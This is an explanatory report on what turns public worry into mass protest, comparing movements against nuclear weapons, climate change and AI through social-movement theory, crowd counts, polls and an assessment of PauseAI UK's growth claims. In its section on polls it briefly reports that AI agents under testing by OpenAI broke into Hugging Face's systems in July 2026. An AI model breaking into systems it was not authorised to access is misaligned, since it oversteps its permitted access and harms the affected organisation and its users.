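# What drives mass public mobilisation over nuclear weapons, climate change and AI

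## How does worry about a danger become mass action?

People have organised against three man-made dangers, nuclear weapons, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). In 1983 about 550,000 people protested in The Hague against the stationing of 48 American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. In 2018 a Swedish schoolgirl, Greta Thunberg, began protesting alone over climate change outside her country's parliament, and her protest grew into a school strike that drew in millions of students. Protest over AI has been far smaller, though polls show that most people worry about it. Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023, partly over AI scripts and digital copies of performers. Google staff walked out over a military contract, and marches in 2026 drew hundreds.

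Sociologists, political scientists and psychologists have long studied why worry does or doesn't lead to protest, mostly in research on social movements. A social movement is a loose network of groups and people with a shared identity who try to bring about or prevent a change in society, largely outside elections and party politics. Mobilisation means people moving from holding a view to acting on it together, by marching, signing, joining, striking or lobbying. Scholars also use the word for what organisers do to bring this about. *The missing link in the diffusion of protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) defines it as the effort to convince potential participants to join. The mobilisation gap is the difference between the number of people who say they are worried and the number who act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, applied the phrase to AI in a funding proposal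 on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support.

Some gap between worry and action is normal. Even a mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population, according to the Dutch social psychologist Bert Klandermans in *Collective Action* (2015). In the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2010, a steady 6 to 7 per cent of people in sixteen countries reported joining a lawful demonstration in the past year, and about a quarter had signed a petition. The puzzle about AI is why the gap is so much wider than usual.

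Opinion, intention and action need to be measured separately, because an opinion poll is weak evidence of what people will do. Salience is how high people rank an issue among important problems, and it can be low even when worry is high. Someone may tell a pollster that AI worries her, then name prices or hospitals as the country's biggest problem. Even if she ranks AI first and intends to join a march, she may miss it because her child is sick.

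### The free-rider problem

Even people who care a good deal have a reason to stay at home, which the American economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Protesters usually want a collective good, such as a treaty or a law against pollution, which benefits everybody whether or not they helped to win it. Each person can therefore free-ride on the efforts of the rest.

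A hypothetical example shows how strong the temptation to stay at home is. Suppose a march has a 30 per cent chance of winning its demand, each marcher raises that chance by one in a million, and victory is worth £5,000 to every citizen. Going costs £60, including fares and the value of a lost Saturday. One more marcher gains an expected £5,000 × 0.000001, or half a penny, from going. If she stays at home, she saves the £60 and still gets the £5,000 if the march succeeds. But if 100,000 people stay at home for this reason, the chance of success falls by ten percentage points, and each of them loses an expected £500 to save £60.

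Raising the personal stakes helps little. Suppose victory would certainly save the marcher's own life, which she values at £2 million. Her expected gain is then £2, still a thirtieth of the cost. Concern for other people changes the result. If ten million citizens would each gain £5,000, her one-in-a-million contribution is worth £50,000 to them in total, which is ample reason to march for anyone who counts their gain as a reason.

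Olson's solution was the selective incentive, a reward only for those who take part or a penalty only for those who don't, such as a popular band at the rally or criticism from friends. Klandermans reports that scholars soon raised two objections. Somebody has to pay for the band, and collecting that money from citizens raises the same free-rider problem. Olson also assumed that people decide alone, when in fact they consult others, feel loyal to them and hold them to promises. His argument explains well why most people stay away, but it explains poorly why anyone turns up.

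People's decision to march also depends on how many others they expect to turn out, because a march of fifty will achieve little. Klandermans describes this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who expect a poor turnout stay at home and so produce one.

In March 1979 a reactor failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and more than 150,000 residents temporarily left their homes. Local people then founded an organisation to prevent the plant's restart and monitor the clean-up. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* reports a 1983 study by Edward Walsh and Rex Warland, which found that only 13 per cent of the residents who agreed with those aims took part. Among the other 87 per cent, just 5 per cent gave the classic free rider's reason, that others could do the job. Another 26 per cent did not know that the organisation existed, and 8 per cent said nobody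 had invited them. Family and personal preoccupations were the reason for 18 per cent, and economic pressures for 7 per cent. A further 5 per cent felt politically powerless.

People may be reluctant to admit to free riding, so the 5 per cent is probably too low. Some of the 26 per cent may also be free riders, since someone who does not want to help has little reason to find out that a group exists. Even so, about a third of the explanations amount to the organisation never having reached the person, which Olson's argument does not account for.

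### From agreeing to going

Klandermans and his colleague Dirk Oegema studied the 1983 demonstration in The Hague to see how movements lose sympathisers before a protest, and their 1987 paper is still the standard account. They identified four steps to taking part. First, a person must belong to the "mobilisation potential", the people who approve of the movement's aims and methods. Second, the campaign must reach that person. Third, the person must want to go. Fourth, he or she must overcome any obstacles on the day.

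Of the people surveyed, 74 per cent opposed the missiles and 4 per cent marched, so about one opponent in eighteen took part.

Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) recall that, in the 1987 study, nobody took part unless the movement had reached them, which was the second step. According to *Micromobilization*, sympathisers passed the third step only if they believed that attending would have some effect, but hardly anyone needed to think it would stop the missiles. It was enough to think that a big crowd would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race. Sympathisers also had to know others who meant to go, and friends, relatives and neighbours mattered more than contact from a peace organisation. Illness and work kept some people away at the fourth step.

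This was one march in one country, at the height of a campaign in which churches preached against the missiles and whole families took part. A weaker movement may lose people at different points. The 4 per cent is therefore better read as the result of a very successful campaign than as the usual turnout when the public is sympathetic.

A later study by the same pair followed a petition against the missiles to compare what people intended with what they did. Of the people who at first intended to sign, 18.2 per cent had changed their minds several months later. Of the rest, 14.8 per cent still did not sign. About seventy in every hundred who had intended to sign therefore did so, though signing takes only a minute. Weak commitment played a part in both cases. People who changed their minds also lacked support from those around them, while those who failed to sign despite still intending to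 lacked contact with others who had signed.

Research on climate protest supports the same conclusion. *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants* (Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann, 2024) summarises Jeroen Van Laer's comparison of people who did and did not make it to a large demonstration in Belgium. Anger about the issue and a sense that their own actions count turned people into sympathisers. Their willingness to go depended more on belonging to organisations and circles of friends, and on believing that people acting together could succeed. The paper then uses survey data from Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom to compare people who were unwilling to protest, people who were willing but never had, and people who had protested. Some characteristics became steadily more common from the first group to the third. Others distinguished the unwilling from everybody else,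 but not the willing from the protesters. If that is right, a campaign can make people willing to protest and still get very few more of them to take part.

Klandermans distinguished consensus mobilisation, which is convincing people that a movement is right, from action mobilisation, which is getting the convinced to do something. Action mobilisation over AI has hardly begun. The poll results suggest that much of the consensus mobilisation is done, at least in the loose sense that most people share the worry, though they may not share the campaigners' aims.

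### Four explanations of why movements arise

The four steps describe where people drop out. An older question is why some dangers produce movements and others don't, and scholars have given four standard answers.

The oldest explanation is that people protest out of grievance, because something has gone wrong for them or offends their sense of right. In the 1890s the French psychologist Gustave Le Bon attributed crowds to social breakdown and thought them irrational. Ted Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970) replaced this with relative deprivation, the feeling of getting less than one deserves compared with one's own past, other people or some standard of justice. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013), in *The social psychology of protest*, report that feeling indignant about being short-changed influences protest more than merely noticing it. They also discuss the "suddenly imposed grievance",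 an unexpected threat to people's rights or circumstances. Walsh developed this idea from the communities around Three Mile Island. But grievances are too common to explain protest on their own. As Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans put it, "grievances abound while protest does not", and the wave of movements in the late 1960s followed years of rising prosperity.

John McCarthy and Mayer Zald concluded in 1977 that grievances are secondary, and that movements grow when somebody can gather the resources to build them, including money, labour and intangibles such as legitimacy. On this view, protest comes from populations that already have dense organisations of their own. The usual example is the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955. Black clergy led it, church finance committees collected its money, and the regular church meeting became the mass meeting. Existing civil rights organisations had been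 unable to mobilise large numbers because they had no such base. Critics replied that early versions of the theory put too much weight on money and help from sympathetic elites, and undervalued what poor communities supply for themselves, above all trust and leadership.

Other researchers looked outside the movement to political opportunity, meaning features of a political system, such as elite allies, divided parties or open procedures, that make protest easier or more promising. Doug McAdam used the idea to explain the rise and decline of the American civil rights movement between 1930 and 1970, and Sidney Tarrow used it to trace how protest in Italy spread from students and workers to almost every part of society. McAdam added a condition he called cognitive liberation, in which people come to see their situation as unjust and open to change, because people don't act on an opening they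 haven't noticed. But an open system also makes protest less necessary, since, as Klandermans observes, people with access to politics have little need to take to the streets. Researchers who compared Switzerland with France found that Swiss movements, which can call referendums, chose milder tactics than French ones. That finding concerns the form of protest and doesn't show how openness affects the number of people who take part.

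The last answer concerns framing, the way a campaign presents a problem. David Snow and Robert Benford argued in 1988 that framing has three jobs, which are to identify what is wrong and who is to blame, to propose a remedy and to give people a reason to act themselves. One leaflet can present an AI system as a threat to human survival while another presents the same system as the reason for a redundancy notice, and the culprits and remedies differ accordingly. Frames can also hold an alliance together. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht read the flyers of the many groups that protested against the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Berlin, and showed how the organisers had tied each group's own concerns to a common definition of the problem. Most research of this kind deals with single cases, though, and it is easy to decide after a movement has grown that its frame must have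 suited its audience.

Klandermans and Oegema argued that separate steps need separate theories, and the four answers roughly match the steps towards joining the demonstration in The Hague. Grievances and frames mainly help explain who sympathises, and organisation mainly helps explain whom the campaign reaches. Political opportunity helps explain whether going seems worthwhile.

### The rival accounts

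Social Change Lab applied these ideas to AI as a checklist in *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025). It listed five ingredients and found most of them weak or missing for AI: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. Its judgement that people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it is hard to reconcile with polls showing majority concern. A deeper problem is that any movement that has failed to grow will lack something on the list, so the list cannot show which absence matters most.

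That requires explanations that lead to different predictions. The table lists the seven current ones, each with the pattern we should find if it is correct.

| Account | What brings people out | What one should find if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | The belief that a catastrophe is near | People who expect disaster soonest protest most, and turnout rises as expected dates draw closer |
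| Acceleration | The sense that change is speeding up beyond anyone's control | Protest follows visible bursts of change, even among people who think catastrophe distant or unlikely |
| Trigger event | An accident, disaster or scandal that suddenly makes a danger visible | Protest jumps within days or weeks of the event and stays low without one |
| Proximate harm | A harm that is happening now or close to home, such as a lost job, a higher power bill or injury to a child | Warnings about such harms move more people than warnings about extinction, and protest gathers where the harm falls |
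| Emotion and efficacy | Anger or hope, joined to the belief that acting can make a difference | Among equally worried people, those who think action works turn out and the merely frightened stay at home |
| Organisation | An invitation from someone they know, usually through a group that already exists | Turnout follows the size and reach of networks far more closely than it follows worry |
| Politics | A demand that many groups can share, with allies in or near power | Similar levels of worry give very different turnouts under different governments and coalitions |

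An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many AI campaigners put this danger first, and they usually demand a pause, meaning a halt to training more capable AI models. A conditional pause applies only if all leading developers stop. So the best-known campaigns about AI rely heavily on the imminence and acceleration accounts, and their demand for a pause depends on the political one.

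Several of these accounts can hold at once, so the useful cases are those where their predictions differ. Somebody who expects no catastrophe for fifty years, but feels that technology is outpacing every institution meant to govern it, would stay at home if imminence is what mobilises people but may well march if acceleration is. Somebody convinced that AI will kill everyone within five years and that nothing can prevent it would be very likely to march if only imminence mattered. Klandermans, however, classes fear as an emotion that makes people hold back and anger as one that makes them approach, and he reports from a study of migrants that a sense of efficacy strengthened anger and reduced fear. If that finding applies here, this person's hopelessness may keep him at home.

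The free-rider calculation is a particular problem for the imminence account. Even a marcher who was certain to be saved if the campaign won could expect a private benefit of only £2 from marching, against a cost of £60. If nearness does bring people out, it must do so in some other way, by making them angry, moving the issue up their list of problems, or persuading them that they owe something to everyone else in danger.

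Trigger events and organisation are hard to separate because they tend to arrive together. Social Change Lab holds that such events mostly amplify movements that already exist. Three Mile Island only partly fits that claim, because the residents founded their organisation after the accident. But even after a frightening accident nearby, a quarter of the sympathisers who stayed away did not know there was anything to join.

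## How large have the nuclear, climate and AI movements been?

The movements against nuclear weapons and over climate change have both drawn hundreds of thousands of people to protests in a single city, and millions to protests across a continent or the world. The biggest march about AI so far, in London on 21 November 2026, drew about 1,000 people by the higher of two estimates. The table's last column gives turnout as a share of the country's population, or of the world's population for the 2019 global strikes.

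| Event | Date | Place | Turnout | Who counted | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition against hydrogen bombs | 1954–55 | Japan | about 32 million signatures | Organisers | 36% |
| End of the Aldermaston march | Easter 1960 | London | 60,000–100,000 | Press and organisers | 0.1–0.2% |
| Rally against nuclear arms | 12 June 1982 | New York | 500,000–1 million | Police, press and organisers | 0.2–0.4% |
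| March against new missiles | 22 October 1983 | London | 200,000–400,000 | Police (low), organisers (high) | 0.4–0.7% |
| Protests against new missiles | 22 October 1983 | West Germany | 1.3 million | Organisers | 2% |
| March against new missiles | 29 October 1983 | The Hague | 550,000 | Organisers | 4% |
| Rally against nuclear power | 23 September 1979 | New York | about 200,000 | Press and organisers | 0.1% |
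| Marches against nuclear power | 26 March 2011 | Four German cities | about 250,000 | Organisers | 0.3% |
| Rally against nuclear power | 16 July 2012 | Tokyo | 75,000–170,000 | Police (low), organisers (high) | 0.1% |
| Earth Day | 22 April 1970 | United States | 20 million | Organisers | 10% |
| People's Climate March | 21 September 2014 | New York | 311,000–400,000 | Organisers | 0.1% |
| Global climate strikes | 20–27 September 2019 | Worldwide | 6–7.6 million | Organisers | 0.1% |
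| March about AI | 28 February 2026 | London | 300–500 | Organisers and press | under 0.001% |
| March about AI | 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | 200–400 | Press | about 0.0001% |
| March about AI | 21 November 2026 | London | "hundreds" to 1,000 | Press | about 0.001% |
| March about AI | 5 December 2026 | London | "hundreds" | Press | about 0.001% or less |

The two largest shares, for the Japanese petition and Earth Day, come from actions that required little of participants. Many people who marked Earth Day, for example, did so in their own classrooms. Marches are easier to compare with one another, if the counts are reliable.

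### How crowds are counted

Counters estimate the size of a stationary crowd by multiplying its area by its density. Herbert Jacobs, a journalism professor at Berkeley, developed the method in the 1960s by watching student rallies from his office, which overlooked a plaza paved in a grid. He allowed ten square feet a person in a loose crowd and four and a half in a dense one. The Great Lawn in Central Park, where the rally of June 1982 took place, covers about thirteen acres, or 566,000 square feet. At four and a half square feet a person, it holds some 126,000 people. If a million took part, most of them were elsewhere in the park or still in the streets, where counting is much harder.

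To estimate the size of a march, counters stand at a fixed point and multiply the number of people passing each minute by the time the march takes to pass. They miss anyone who joins further on or leaves early, so careful counts use several points. The organisers of the People's Climate March placed 35 spotters along the route, and a mathematician used the results to estimate a crowd of 311,000. The organisers later raised the figure to 400,000.

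Organisers want a high crowd estimate, while police and city officials may want a low one. For the climate strike in New York on 20 September 2019, the organisers claimed 250,000 people and the mayor's office 60,000. Worldwide totals are even less reliable, since they add up hundreds of unchecked local claims. An error by a factor of two or even four hardly affects a comparison between The Hague and any AI march, where the difference is several hundredfold, but it matters a great deal in judging whether the AI marches are growing.

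### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and radioactive ash fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Women in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, took a leading part in a petition against hydrogen bombs. It spread across Japan and passed 32 million signatures in 1955, when the country had about 89 million people. No later petition against nuclear weapons drew signatures from as large a share of a country's population, though West Germany's Krefeld Appeal against new nuclear missiles collected more than four million in the early 1980s.

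At Easter 1958, British anti-nuclear protesters marched about fifty miles over four days from London to Aldermaston, where the government designed its nuclear weapons. As many as 10,000 gathered at the end. From 1959 the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) reversed the route so that the march finished in Trafalgar Square, where the crowd was easier to join. The crowd grew to between 60,000 and 100,000 in 1960. Organisers claimed 150,000 in 1962, and the marches then shrank.

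The second wave was much larger. In October 1983 nearly three million people demonstrated across western Europe against the stationing of new American missiles, with marches of several hundred thousand in Rome, Brussels, Bonn, London and The Hague. The Dutch march was the largest relative to population, with about one resident in 26 taking part. Klandermans and Oegema found a similar share in their survey, where 4 per cent of people had marched, but they surveyed only one community near Utrecht, so the match may be partly coincidence.

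Protest against nuclear power never reached these numbers. Its largest rally in the United States, in New York in September 1979, drew around 200,000 people six months after the Three Mile Island accident. Up to 150,000 marched in Bonn the following month. The German marches of March 2011 came two weeks after the meltdowns at Fukushima. Japan's largest rally against nuclear power came sixteen months after the disaster, when organisers counted 170,000 people in a Tokyo park and the police counted 75,000.

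### Climate

Climate campaigners inherited a large environmental movement. Earth Day in April 1970, which the American senator Gaylord Nelson proposed as a national day of teaching about the environment, reached about 2,000 colleges and 10,000 schools. Its themes were smog, sewage, pesticides and oil spills, and hardly anyone was thinking about global warming. The figure of 20 million participants includes people at local events of every kind, from lectures to litter-picking, so it is weak evidence of how many would have travelled to a march.

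The People's Climate March of 2014 was the first climate protest to draw hundreds of thousands of people in a single city. The school strikes surpassed it on 15 March 2019, when students in more than 100 countries took part and organisers counted over 1.4 million. That September, adults joined them for a week of strikes. German organisers claimed 1.4 million participants on the first day alone, about 1.7 per cent of the population. In New Zealand, 170,000 people protested on 27 September, roughly 3.5 per cent of the population and a similar share to the Dutch march of 1983.

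No climate protest since has come near those numbers. Organisers claimed 100,000 marchers in Glasgow during the 2021 United Nations climate conference, 75,000 in New York in September 2023 and 85,000 in The Hague that November. Tens of thousands marched in Belém, Brazil, during the 2025 conference.

### AI

A few small campaigns organise most protest about AI itself. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants a pause until developers know how to make more capable models safe. Pull the Plug, a British group that started around the turn of 2026, campaigns mainly about harm AI is already doing. Stop the AI Race, which the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi leads in San Francisco, asks the head of every large AI company to promise a conditional pause.

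PauseAI's British chapter and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The news site Transformer, in *Scream if you want to move slower!*, also estimated 300 at the peak, and gave Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered marching "with thousands of other people". The estimates of 300 and 500 are roughly consistent, since the higher one covers the whole day. The claim of thousands is not credible, because the organisers had good reason to report a high turnout and claimed only hundreds.

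The counts for San Francisco conflict more seriously. Trazzi claimed nearly 200 people for a march on 21 March, according to Financial Express (2026). One of the speakers recalled about 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens outside Anthropic's office, where the march began. For the next march, on 11 July, Financial Express gave about 400. Hindustan Times, in *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*, cited the local San Francisco Chronicle for its lower figure of over 200. The writer Robin Sloan (2026), who joined the march, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. Two of the three estimates therefore suggest a crowd nearer 200 than 400, which would make the July march little bigger than the one in March.

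Later gatherings in the city were smaller. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens of marchers on 17 September, and Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* reported about 150 people outside OpenAI on 14 November. The November rally was one of about twenty the campaign had announced worldwide, so total turnout across them may have been higher than in July.

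An action can also be large because it happens in many places. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, an American group that climate, civil rights and trade union leaders founded in August, held walkouts in 50 cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people in San Francisco, and News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at one New York college. If the 50 sites averaged between 25 and 50 people, the national total was between 1,250 and 2,500. That estimate relies on reports from only two sites, but if it is right, the walkout was larger than any march about AI.

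In mid-November, nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in Connecticut after the school used AI to make a poster of one of them (WSHU, *New Haven students walk out over AI*, 2026). Trazzi claimed about the same turnout for the March protest in San Francisco, a city of about 800,000 people where several AI companies have their headquarters.

On 21 November, PauseAI UK led a march in London from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) reported roughly 1,000 marchers, as did CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reported hundreds. Yeni Şafak also reported hundreds, but its interviews came from Anadolu, so it is hardly an independent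 source. The two figures could be compatible, since a crowd of 800 could be described either way. On either figure, it was probably the largest march about AI to date.

Two weeks later, Pull the Plug held its own march along much the same route, and A News reported that hundreds attended. Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported it. People came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff, and some belonged to campaigns against local data centres, which have grown larger than protests about AI itself.

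AI protest groups also have few members. Pull the Plug had about 300 in autumn 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, and volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI across all its countries peaked at 681 in one week. By contrast, CND grew from about 4,000 national members in 1980 to roughly 100,000 by the mid-1980s.

The AI movement has drawn fewer people to marches than to petitions or strikes. More than 100,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. That number is equal to a few hundredths of one per cent of the American population, whereas a third of Japan's population signed a petition against nuclear weapons in 1955. The Hollywood strikes of 2023, which were only partly about AI, involved unions with about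 11,500 writers and 160,000 performers. No other action on AI has had a comparable turnout.

Americans still protest in large numbers. On 17 October 2026, three days before the AI walkout, an estimated 9 million people attended about 3,000 "No Kings" rallies against President Trump (San Francisco Bay Times, *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization*, 2026). The average rally drew about 3,000 people, three times the highest estimate for any AI march, and total attendance was about 2.6 per cent of the US population.

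### The movements at the same age

AI protest is young, so it should arguably be compared with the nuclear and climate movements when they were young too. The result of that comparison depends on when each movement is taken to have begun.

The AI movement is far smaller than the nuclear and climate movements were at the same age. CND held its first Aldermaston march within two months of its public launch and filled Trafalgar Square two years later. Thunberg began her school strike alone in August 2018, and millions of people took part thirteen months later. PauseAI has been organising for more than three years without drawing crowds of similar size.

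The AI movement is larger than the climate movement was at the same age, counting from when the public first heard about each danger. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the United States Senate that global warming had begun, and newspapers put it on their front pages. Four years later there had been no mass march about climate. A London march in December 2005 drew about 10,000 people, and the first crowd in the hundreds of thousands came 26 years after Hansen's testimony. AI became a subject of daily conversation when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the AI movement drew a crowd of 1,000 four years later. That is far smaller than the early response to the hydrogen bomb, when opponents collected 32 million signatures in well under two years.

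The second way of counting time seems fairer for comparing media attention, and the first for comparing organising effort, but neither accounts for the help a campaign gets from existing organisations. The school strikers could call on environmental groups that had been growing since the first Earth Day in 1970, while PauseAI had no comparable groups to draw on.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

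PauseAI UK thinks its marches are on the way to becoming very large. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's 2026 review of its work, reports "(very) roughly exponential growth", with attendance doubling about every seven months.

The claim has passed one test. Starting from 300 people on 28 February, it predicts about 710 on 21 November, and reports for that day range from hundreds to 1,000. If the trend continued from 1,000, marches would reach one million people after ten more doublings, or 70 months, in September 2032. After sixteen doublings, in spring 2036, 65 million people would be marching, which is nearly everyone in Britain. The growth therefore has to stop at some point, but the formula doesn't predict at what size.

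The counts also don't establish how fast the marches are growing now. The next table gives the doubling time between the two London marches under different readings of the same reports, taking "hundreds" to mean 500.

| 28 February | 21 November | Doubling time | A million marchers by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 5 months | January 2031 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 9 months | February 2034 |
| 300 | 500 | 12 months | September 2037 |
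| 500 | 500 | no growth | never |

The estimated growth rate depends as much on which events are compared as on how the crowds are counted. PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug supplied equal numbers in February, so its own contingent was about 150. It led the November march, and growth from 150 to 1,000 would mean doubling about every three months. A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 drew only a few dozen people, according to Transformer. If that means 50, growth to February's 300 eight months later also implies doubling about every three months. In San Francisco, 150 to 200 people marched in March and about 150 in mid-November, when a steady doubling every seven months would have produced 325 to 430.

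With so few events, one popular speaker or one alarming week of news can change the whole trend. Movements that later stall also often grow fast at first. The crowd at the end of the Aldermaston march grew from as many as 10,000 in 1958 to between 60,000 and 100,000 in 1960, doubling every seven to nine months, but the marches were shrinking within a few years.

PauseAI UK's theory for why the growth should continue is that people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI. It assumes that these thresholds follow a bell curve, and expects progress in AI to carry more and more people past theirs. But a bell curve does not produce steady doubling. Suppose the evidence advances by one standard deviation (the usual measure of a curve's spread) each year, starting three below the average person's threshold. The share who are worried rises seventeenfold in the first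 year, from 0.13 per cent to 2.3 per cent, then sevenfold to 16 per cent, then threefold to 50 per cent. Each doubling takes longer than the last unless the evidence accumulates faster and faster. The theory is also about worry, and the same review concedes that worry does not turn into organised action by itself.

### Turnout against worry

AI should have had far larger marches by now if worry drove turnout directly. Reuters and Ipsos found in May 2023 that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten the future of civilisation. In June 2025 YouGov asked a narrower question and found 43 per cent concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. Worry has probably risen since those polls, because in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

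These levels resemble those at the height of the nuclear and climate movements. Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 1984 that 38 per cent of Americans, and half of those under 30, thought an all-out nuclear war likely within ten years. In November 2019, two months after the largest climate strikes, a survey by Yale and George Mason universities found 66 per cent of Americans at least somewhat worried about global warming and 30 per cent very worried. Expecting a nuclear war is a stronger view than being somewhat worried about warming, so the percentages can't be ranked. But they all lie within a factor of about two, while turnout differs by a factor of hundreds.

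London has hosted marches for all three causes, so it allows the most direct comparison. Between 200,000 and 400,000 people marched there against nuclear missiles in 1983, and organisers counted about 100,000 at the climate strike of 20 September 2019. At most 1,000 joined the AI march of November 2026. If one British adult in ten is seriously worried about AI, which is a deliberately low guess, that is about 5.5 million people, of whom at most one in 5,500 marched. Among Dutch opponents of the missiles, one in eighteen marched.

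There is now a similar gap between fear of nuclear war and protest against nuclear weapons. In a May 2025 YouGov poll in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, between 41 and 55 per cent of people, depending on the country, thought a third world war likely within five to ten years, and a majority in each country expected it to involve nuclear weapons. That is at least as much fear as Yankelovich and Doble found in America in 1984, yet no demonstration against nuclear weapons in any of the five countries has since come close to the size of the 1983 crowds.

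## Do people mobilise when they think catastrophe is near?

Campaigns about nuclear weapons, climate change and AI have all told the public that time is running out. Since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the American atomic bomb project, has published a Doomsday Clock, whose distance from midnight shows how close its experts think humanity is to catastrophe. Climate campaigners said in 2018 that the world had twelve years to avert catastrophe, and some AI campaigners think it has less time than that. Using these warnings to mobilise people assumes the imminence account, which holds that people mobilise when they think catastrophe is near.

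If that account is right, turnout should rise and fall with the danger people perceive. Nuclear weapons are the best test case because pollsters have asked Americans about the chance of another world war since 1944, and mass protest against the weapons has grown and faded twice in that time.

### Fear of war and protest against the bomb

By the late 1970s, pollsters had asked Americans some 200 times whether they expected a world war within a given number of years. In *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, Mueller (1979) found that the share expecting war rose after the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950, the Hungarian and Suez crises of 1956 and the Berlin crisis of 1961. It also moved with the amount of threatening news on the front page of the *New York Times*.

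Protest followed them much less closely. Atomic scientists led a first wave of public concern about the bomb just after the Second World War, but according to Meyer's paper on the history of nuclear protest, *How to Save the World*, it lasted only a few years, until people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. Something similar happened during the campaign against nuclear testing in the late 1950s. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) says American opposition to the tests weakened when tension with the Soviet Union rose and strengthened when it eased. This is the reverse of what the imminence account predicts, perhaps because people who expect a Soviet attack soon want more bombs and worry about fallout only when they feel safer.

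The Berlin crisis gives the account more support. In the summer of 1961 President Kennedy warned of nuclear war on television and urged Americans to prepare shelters, and the government answered many anxious requests by distributing 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. Protest also grew. A new group, Women Strike for Peace, drew 50,000 women in sixty cities, and in February 1962 some 5,000 students went to Washington to demand disarmament. But Boyer traces part of this growth to a quarrel among campaigners. In 1960 a senator accused SANE, the main American group against testing, of harbouring communists. SANE expelled them, its student branch broke away, and independent campus groups sprang up that preferred marching to lobbying.

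Smith's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* calls the crisis of October 1962 the closest the world has come to a nuclear third world war. Mueller found almost no polls on war expectations from those weeks, so we don't know how many people expected war. The crisis ended in less than a fortnight, leaving little time to organise, and the American anti-nuclear movement then collapsed. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds, but only 25 delegates came in the spring of 1964, and the union disbanded. Abroad, the Easter marches that had begun at Aldermaston grew from about 200,000 people in thirteen countries in 1962 to about half a million in twenty countries in 1964, when the danger seemed to have passed.

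The next table shows polls alongside protest over a longer period. The figures for 1959 and 1965 come from Boyer, and the one for 1976 comes from Mueller. The Gallup figures for 1982 and 1998 come from Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*, and those for 1983 and 1989 come from an economics paper, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. The last row comes from YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US will get into a nuclear war*.

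| Date | What Americans told pollsters | Protest against nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the most urgent national problem | Growing in the United States and Britain |
| 1965 | 16% named it | American groups shrinking or gone |
| 1976 | 43% expected a world war within ten years | Very little |
| April 1982 | 48% thought the country likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years | 500,000 to 1 million in New York that June |
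| Late 1983 | 52% put the chance of a world war within ten years at half or more | Nearly 3 million across western Europe that October |
| 1989 | 29% put it that high | Small |
| 1998 | 37% thought a nuclear war likely within ten years | Small |
| Autumn 2025 | 46% thought so | Small |

The account fits the 1980s, when fear and protest fell together, though the polls were taken too far apart to show which fell first. It fits 2025 poorly. That year almost the same share of Americans expected a nuclear war within ten years as in April 1982, and 65 per cent said they were concerned about living through one. Half thought the chance of nuclear war had grown over the previous decade. Yet the American movement has been mostly dormant since the Cold War ended, as the political scientist Michael Heaney observes.

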